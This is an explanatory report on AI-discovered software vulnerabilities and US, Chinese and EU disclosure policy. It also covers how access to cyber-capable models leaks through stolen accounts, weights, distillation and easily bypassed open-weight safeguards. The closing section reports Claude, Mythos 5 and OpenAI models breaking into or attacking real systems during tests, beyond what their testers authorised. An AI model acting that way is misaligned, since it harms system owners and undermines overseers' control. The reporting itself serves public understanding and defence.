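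Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said the company's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". This criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had justified its own restrictions on Mythos by warning how dangerous the model was. A company that tells a government its product is too dangerous for the public should expect officials to want to choose the customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in mid-July the administration was still deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

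### Early access under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order on frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

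Under the order, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order's wording, the government gets access before the trusted partners as well as the public, so a review could also delay defenders. News reports often describe the 30 days only as a period before public release. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

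The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. But the government relied on export control law, a separate power, for the June shutdown. A developer that refuses early access knows that the government can restrict its model under that law, which makes it harder to treat the request as optional.

The order gives the NSA a role much like its role in the VEP, whose secretariat it runs. The agency gains from early access because it could use a new model to search for zero-days before other defenders have it. The order requires rules on confidentiality and on how officials use the models, but it doesn't limit the government to testing them. A zero-day that officials found with a model would normally have to go through the VEP. It isn't public whether the confidentiality terms could bring such a flaw under the VEP's exceptions.

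### What has happened since the order

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration didn't publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A source familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies are supposed to submit models that are almost ready for release, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the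 developer's employees have limited use of them. If this account is right, the government is asking developers to accept tighter rules than they usually set for themselves.

OpenAI's Astra is the best-known model to go through a review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process" shortly before the release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The government hasn't published what it tested or found, so outsiders can't tell whether the review changed the model or its safeguards.

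The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters to American allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested several of these models.

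### Who missed out

The June order most clearly harmed foreign users. It cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely, and when Anthropic announced the end of the export controls, it restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. Glasswing partners abroad probably kept Mythos Preview, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. Neither Anthropic nor the government has quantified the harm from the interruption. Defenders who could use Mythos Preview throughout may have lost little in two weeks, but foreign companies that had started to rely on Fable learned that the US government could cut off their access in an evening.

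A security company can suffer when its rivals get a better model first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access favour established testing firms. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or public record must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply at all, even though they have traditionally found many of the flaws that vendors patch.

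Nobody appears to have compared security at organisations with and without privileged access, so there is no good estimate of how many break-ins the restrictions prevented or caused. The advantage of early access was probably short, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's exploit ability within six months and the public got Fable within about nine weeks. A few months can still matter a lot to an organisation with thousands of unpatched flaws. Small hospitals, banks and utilities are the most likely to have needed the time, and the order told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help them access security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

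Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-weight models were largely left out of the preview of the government's framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the administration to publish the text. According to Nolan, avoiding the reviews that their larger rivals face could help these developers catch up, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The framework is also weaker because it apparently excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor any government can choose who uses it.

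## What happens to the flaws these models find

People with privileged access to the strongest models find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them. Until the software's maker releases a patch, each flaw gives the few people who know about it a way into somebody's computers. A thief could use an AI company's collection of flaws in the same way as a government's stockpile, even though the company collects flaws to get them fixed and the government keeps them to use.

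### The Glasswing backlog

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover Project Glasswing up to 22 May 2026. By then the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the flaws the partners found had patches.

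Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. The table shows what had happened to those 6,202.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
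| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows don't fit together exactly. The 530 reports include about 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request, and the severity ratings for those are the model's own estimates. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, and that it probably missed some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. It also accepted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only patched flaws, it is too low because it leaves out those that are taking longer to fix. RAND couldn't simply average the lifespans of flaws that had already become public for the same reason.

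Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security advises on disclosure, described a similar situation that summer. She wrote in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs had patches, and complained that Anthropic had not updated its public count since 22 May.

Anthropic's backlog held 1,282 serious open-source flaws, of which 827 were awaiting a report and 455 were known to maintainers but not yet patched. Healey's best estimate of the whole American stockpile in 2016 was 50 or 60. His figure covers flaws that an agency wanted to use, and many of Anthropic's would be useless to an attacker. But if one in twenty could support a working exploit, those alone would be enough to equal the stockpile he estimated. The backlog figure also leaves out the partners' flaws and the 4,450 findings that nobody had checked.

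Anthropic's dashboard tracks findings from first candidate to public advisory, according to the security company Fluid Attacks. A thief would look for these records first, but they would probably also let Anthropic tell every affected maintainer if somebody stole the backlog. The CIA couldn't do that for its losses after Vault 7.

### Why repairs take so long

Finding a flaw used to be the slow part, but now the slow part is the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the model's result, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, who in many open-source projects is a volunteer, then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else.

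Until early 2026, maintainers complained mainly about worthless AI-generated reports. Sidechannels quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, describing the change in March: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched. Now we have real reports." Good reports take maintainers more work than bad ones because they can't throw them away. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to write patches.

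Not every project has many new flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, ran Mythos on its 178,000 lines of code and found the results no more advanced than those of existing tools, according to Resilient Cyber. Other people had already used AI to search curl for flaws for months, so there may have been fewer left to find.

Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Those flaws may have been less serious than the 75 in the table, but the customers didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company to fix them. A recent release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

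More patches give customers more to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said every team he had worked with was behind before AI arrived. He pointed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It has over 1,600 entries, and federal agencies miss its mandatory deadlines. Agencies that are late to patch flaws attackers already use will probably be even later to patch flaws that only a model has found.

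CISA has responded by telling organisations to choose which flaws to fix first. Its acting director called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, and in September the agency stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). Moussouris doubts that anyone can set priorities centrally, because the right order for a hospital differs from that for a bank.

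### How long a private finder waits

No general law governs what an American company does with a flaw it finds in someone else's software. Anthropic follows the customary limits of 90 and 45 days, with extensions in some cases. These restrict how long a maintainer can delay a repair, and the 90 days normally start when the finder reports the flaw. Custom sets no limit on how long the finder can hold a flaw before reporting it, so the 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported were under no deadline, and neither were the thousands of unchecked ones.

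Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used products, plans to give makers less time. It will move to a 60-day window in February 2027 and a 30-day window in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. A shorter window makes sense if other people are likely to find the same flaw. The earlier formula for rediscovery also works for windows shorter than a year, with *t* as the number of days divided by 365:

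| Window | Yearly chance (*p*) of 13% | Yearly chance (*p*) of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| 60 days | 2.3% | 10.8% |
| 30 days | 1.1% | 5.5% |

Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 hardly matters at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it prevents about one rediscovery for every ten flaws if the maker finishes the patch in time. The real gain may be smaller, since Herr and colleagues found that most rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month. If the patch isn't ready after 30 days, attackers learn from the publication about a flaw that users can't yet patch. Google and Microsoft can probably meet such a deadline more easily than the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down.

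OpenAI has proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. It came out of a two-month effort to fix two flaws in PHP, the language behind a large number of websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. This is a clear example of the rediscovery that makes secrecy risky. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

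1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence.
3. The responders inform governments.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. The maintainers release the patch, and the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

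The maintainers decide which organisations hear about a flaw early. They consider an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can handle sensitive information. They might give some organisations only signs of an attack to look for, and others a working exploit.

Telling another organisation about a flaw protects more users, but that organisation could leak it. If each one has a 0.5% chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten organisations and 39% with a hundred. The 0.5% is invented, but the example shows why OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance early warning against secrecy. It has also asked how long the windows should be, so the plan doesn't yet replace the 90-day custom.

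In the PHP case, the responders told CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, international partners and a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. They all learned of the flaws before most people who run PHP did.

### Gold Eagle

The American government also wants finders to send it flaws directly. Its new *clearinghouse*, a central body that collects reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair, is called Gold Eagle. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The administration launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late, and said it was relying on agencies' existing powers.

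The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one, even anonymously, according to the law firm Steptoe. The clearinghouse is supposed to remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and send the most urgent ones to people who can fix them. It also coordinates searches so that participants don't all scan the same program.

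Gold Eagle will look for flaws as well as collect them. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* quotes a senior official as saying it would use closed models, including Mythos. So the government will learn of some zero-days before the software's makers do.

The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when it formed the clearinghouse. Steptoe goes further and lists the director as one of its members. The White House's launch statement (2026) mentions the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, but not the NSA itself. The government has published nothing on whether NSA staff can read the incoming reports.

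The results so far are hard to judge. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The launch announcement didn't say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or how many had patches. It also named no participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part and WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* confirms that the water industry's information-sharing group is involved.

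### What critics doubt about Gold Eagle

Critics told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the programme was too small for the job. Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon team that handles reports didn't have enough paid analysts and that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Researchers outside the programme will also keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, head of the security firm Chainguard, expected most people who find flaws to tell the software's maker first and use Gold Eagle only for flaws that need national coordination.

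Alex Stamos, the security chief of the firm Corridor, saw no need for it. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role and which the administration had cut back. Others thought the Treasury lacked the necessary experience. Private groups have also set up their own programmes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, and Chainguard runs Athena, so Lorenc has a commercial interest in one of the private alternatives.

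Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws gives spies and criminals one "bug jackpot" to target instead of a thousand separate projects. The history of the NSA's and CIA's tools supports her warning. Gold Eagle can reduce this risk by deleting old reports or storing them separately, but it can't avoid it, because someone has to hold many reports in one place to remove duplicates and rank them by urgency.

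Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate to report a flaw with no fix without clearer legal protection. Their main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that Congress had extended the law only to 30 September 2026. The official who briefed reporters in July said that without a renewal, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, suggested that contracts with participants could provide some of the missing protection.

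### Whether an agency may keep a reported flaw

Neither Order 14409 nor the launch statement forbids agencies from keeping a flaw that reaches Gold Eagle. The order describes the clearinghouse's job as finding, checking and repairing flaws, and it doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers.

The strongest limit is in the 2015 act, which lets agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes. The main one is protecting computer systems, but the list also includes stopping a specific threat of death or serious economic harm and investigating certain crimes. This appears to rule out keeping a flaw for general spying, though an agency facing a terrorist plot might argue that stopping it is a listed purpose. The limit covers only information shared under the act, so it would not apply to a flaw that Gold Eagle itself finds using Mythos, and it might not apply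 to a report from a researcher abroad.

Keeping a reported flaw secret would often be pointless, because if the finder has also told the maker, a patch will come whatever the agency decides. The more realistic danger is that an agency uses the flaw in the weeks before the patch. Current and former officials described the NSA doing something similar with flaws it found itself and later disclosed.

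The plan to coordinate scanning could also help an intelligence agency find zero-days that are likely to last. A list of the programs that defenders are searching shows which ones they aren't, so the agency would know where to look. There is no evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle in this way, but a published rule barring its offensive staff from the clearinghouse's records would make it easier for companies to trust the programme.

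### Compulsory reporting in China and the European Union

China's rule leaves finders little choice about whom they tell. Since 1 September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also restricts publishing a flaw before there is a patch and disclosing it to foreigners other than the product's maker.

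In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and thought this probably reflected the rule's first full year.

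Cary and Del Rosso's evidence is stronger than Microsoft's because it shows how an intelligence agency gets access to flaw reports. Microsoft's evidence is a change over one year, which could have other causes. Neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Still, an agency that learns of a flaw 48 hours after the software's maker does will usually have time to use it, because few makers can write and distribute a patch in two days.

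The rule could also apply to flaws that American models find. A multinational that sells its products in China and searches its own code with Mythos may have to report what it finds to the Chinese ministry. Glasswing partners could then give a foreign government the results of a programme meant to keep such flaws from attackers. How often this happens depends on how each company interprets the rule and where it develops its products.

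The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires much less. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital parts have had to report a vulnerability only if someone is actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA.

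| | United States (Gold Eagle) | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which flaws | Any that a finder chooses to send | Flaws in the company's own products | Flaws that attackers are using |
| First deadline | None | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Carnegie Mellon's platform, for the clearinghouse | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |

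The European reporting duty would not cover most flaws that Mythos finds, because nobody is known to be using them in attacks. But an exploited flaw may still have no patch after 24 hours, and a leaked report could help other attackers. In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts asked for an explicit ban on using these reports for surveillance or attack. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws reduces the risk they described, since intelligence agencies gain less from learning about a flaw after someone has detected its use.

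Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes the summary of an article that calls for internationally coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Such coordination looks unlikely while vulnerability reports in one large country reach its intelligence service.

### What the flood does to the VEP

In *After the Flood*, published by Lawfare on 21 September 2026, Healey and Daniel argue that the VEP must change to handle the large number of flaws that AI will find. They also recall that NSA hackers considered some zero-days so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the VEP.

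If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a year and disputed every one, the Equities Review Board would face about 83 at each monthly meeting. At five minutes each, that would take about seven hours, and five minutes is hardly enough to explain what each product does. The board's load would be smaller in practice because it hears only disputes. But experts in every member agency have five days to decide whether each submitted flaw matters to them, even if it never reaches the board. The most likely shortcut is to accept the submitting agency's recommendation, which would return much of the decision to the agency that wants to use the flaw.

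Whether a flaw found with a company's model falls under the VEP depends on who finds it. The 2017 charter makes no exception for flaws that agencies find with AI:

| How the government learns of the flaw | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| An agency's employee or contractor finds it with a model | Normally yes |
| Officials find it while testing a model before release | Probably, unless a non-disclosure term exempts it |
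| Someone reports it to Gold Eagle for repair | Unclear, though such reports normally go to the maker |
| A company finds it and tells only the maker | No |

Testing before release is the most important of the unclear cases. Order 14409 provides for confidentiality terms, presumably to protect the developer's secrets. If these terms also covered what the model produced, an agency could treat a zero-day found in the test as exempt, much as the FBI's contract kept its iPhone tool out of review in 2016. A developer could prevent this by stating in the agreement that flaws in other companies' products are not confidential.

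A model also produces thousands of unchecked candidate flaws, and the charter doesn't say when one of them becomes a discovered vulnerability. An agency could leave its candidates unchecked, submit nothing, and confirm a flaw only when it needed one. It could also discard them all and run the search again before an operation. In either case, the annual review would find few retained flaws, although the agency could break into as many systems as before. The board decides about one flaw at a time and has no say in which models an agency may use to find more.

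## How access to a model can leak

People have four main ways to get the abilities of a frontier cyber model without its developer's approval. They can use someone else's account, steal the model's weights, train another model on its answers, or wait for a competitor to publish a similar model.

| Route | What an outsider gains | Would the developer notice? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
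| Someone else's account | Use of the model until the access ends | It can, if it monitors use | It can end the access but not recover the flaws found |
| Stolen weights | The model itself, without monitoring | Possibly not | No |
| Distillation | Some of the model's ability | Probably, if the campaign is large | It can close the accounts but not remove what the copy has learned |
| A competitor's open-weight model | A similar model some months later | Yes, because publication is public | No |

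### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

A few members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The evidence also included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, Fortune (2026) reports.

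Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence of effects on its core systems or access beyond that vendor. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

Two weeks of access to this model could have been very valuable, since Anthropic's engineers had got a complete exploit from it overnight. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic could check this only if it had records of the group's requests.

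A developer should be able to detect this kind of misuse, because every request goes through computers it controls. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the group before reporters did. If the members really weren't asking the model to hack anything, automatic checks for hacking would have found little.

Monitoring is harder when customers don't want the developer to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes automatic checks that Anthropic has announced for these customers. These checks might still catch a thief who asks for exploits.

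Ending access is easier, and a developer can end it for only some users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that after the American export order in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the preview version.

### The risk from many partners

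Every organisation with privileged access gives outsiders another possible way in. Let *q* be the chance that someone compromises a given partner's access in a year, and *n* the number of partners. If the partners' risks are independent, the formula for rediscovery applies here too, with partners in place of years:

chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Partners | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | Average number compromised at 1% |
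|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 2 |
| 650 | 48% | 99.9% | 6.5 |

Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in April and about 200 after it expanded in June, and Google's Fairwind Program started with more than 650. The values of *q*, each partner's yearly risk of compromise, are invented because no developer has published a rate. At 1%, a compromise somewhere is likely in any large programme. But each partner's security matters as much as the number of partners. A programme with 200 partners at 0.25% each would be about as likely to suffer a compromise as one with 50 partners at 1%.

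Independence means that a break-in at one partner doesn't change the chance of a break-in at another. But partners often share suppliers and software. As an extreme case, suppose all 200 partners use the same login service, and the only danger is a 1% yearly chance of a break-in there. The chance of any compromise is then 1%, not 87%, but a single break-in exposes all 200 partners. The average number compromised is two a year in both cases. So when partners share weaknesses, the formula overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how many partners could be exposed at once. The Mythos Preview case had this kind of connection, because information stolen from one company helped outsiders get in through another.

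A compromised account is much less serious than a stolen model. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the intruder can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use it without an account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that once weights are public, people can remove a model's safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Thieves can do the same with stolen weights, though fewer people have them. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware, which would limit many criminals but not a government.

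In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND set out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND described the level 3 attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. That was before AI models could do much of this work. A smaller group can presumably now achieve what RAND expected from ten people, so defences designed for level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop the same criminals.

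Anthropic announced stricter protections for its weights in May 2025. It said they should stop most criminal groups but weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly RAND's level 3, except that it excludes some of the insiders level 3 covers. Joshua Schulte, who stole exploits from the CIA, and Peter Williams, who stole them from an American contractor, were both insiders with extensive access. Anthropic announced these protections almost a year before Mythos Preview, and its security has probably improved since.

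Outsiders have since tested part of that security. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, reports that researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages and details of job offers. Anthropic said its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said the researchers did not reach the weights, the source code or customers' conversations.

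It is worrying that an AI agent got into Anthropic's business systems so quickly, because an intruder could use internal messages to plan a further attack. The researchers were not auditing how the company protects its weights, and nothing in the account suggests that they came close to them.

A developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, just as the CIA didn't notice Schulte's theft. But the files are large, so transferring them takes time and is easier to spot. One of Anthropic's 2025 measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a frontier cyber model's weights, but that is weak evidence that nobody has.

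A developer can't recall or patch a stolen copy of its model. It can use its own copy to search for the flaws the thief is most likely to find, and warn the makers of the affected software. This would only partly work, because separate searches with the same model often find different flaws and makers need time to patch the flaws.

### Distillation

*Distillation* is training one model on another model's answers so that it copies some of its ability. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

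That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from a large volume of similar requests across many accounts. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic noticed the campaigns only after the laboratories had collected a great many answers.

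The evidence that these laboratories were responsible comes mostly from Anthropic, which says it identified them with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories and used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) noted that illicit distillation is hard to distinguish from normal industry practice. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a laboratory's model improved.

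The link to hacking is even weaker. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, and took place before it announced Mythos Preview. They could still have improved hacking ability indirectly, since Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. But Z.ai, which later made the open-weight model GLM-5.3, was not one of the three laboratories.

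The Decoder reports a White House adviser's accusation against Moonshot and suggests that a model distilled from one with safeguards may learn little about building exploits, because the original refuses most such requests and so gives few examples to copy. If that is right, an account with reduced safeguards would be especially useful for distillation. But it would be harder to use on this scale, because developers approve far fewer of these accounts and millions of requests from one customer would stand out.

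### Open-weight models catching up

A competitor can also build a similar model without taking anything from the developer. If the competitor publishes the weights, anyone can get that model, including people the original developer would have refused.

In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open-weight model in its tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

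Open-weight models were also cheaper, which lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

That month, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

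| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to hack. The comparison is limited because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only a few tests. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

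The gap in exploit-building soon narrowed. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, of the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on the same exploit benchmark. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. This was a small version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and the partners' advantage lasted only until the weights came out.

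*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a September report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the main difference between hosted and downloadable models doesn't depend on its figures. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't make people who have downloaded the weights use a safer version.

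Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, combines several hacking benchmarks to estimate that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Later that month, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mythos Preview had done similar work in June, when only approved customers could use it.

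The gap has since stayed about the same while both kinds of model have improved. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

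Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models overall. The estimates for hacking and general ability use different tests, so the difference between them is only approximate.

An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving cybersecurity. This is persuasive as a long-term forecast, but a delay of five or six months still helps if software makers use it to patch the flaws that the next open-weight model will find. Because the delay is short, a thief also gains less from stealing weights, since a similar model will probably be free to download within the year.

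### Models that act outside their limits

Unlike a stored exploit, an AI model can take actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case.

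The models' behaviour contributed to the incidents, as did the mistake in the test environment. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a separate test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access but took actions on the live internet that the testers hadn't authorised. Other developers' models have done similar things. The Decoder reports that in July, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

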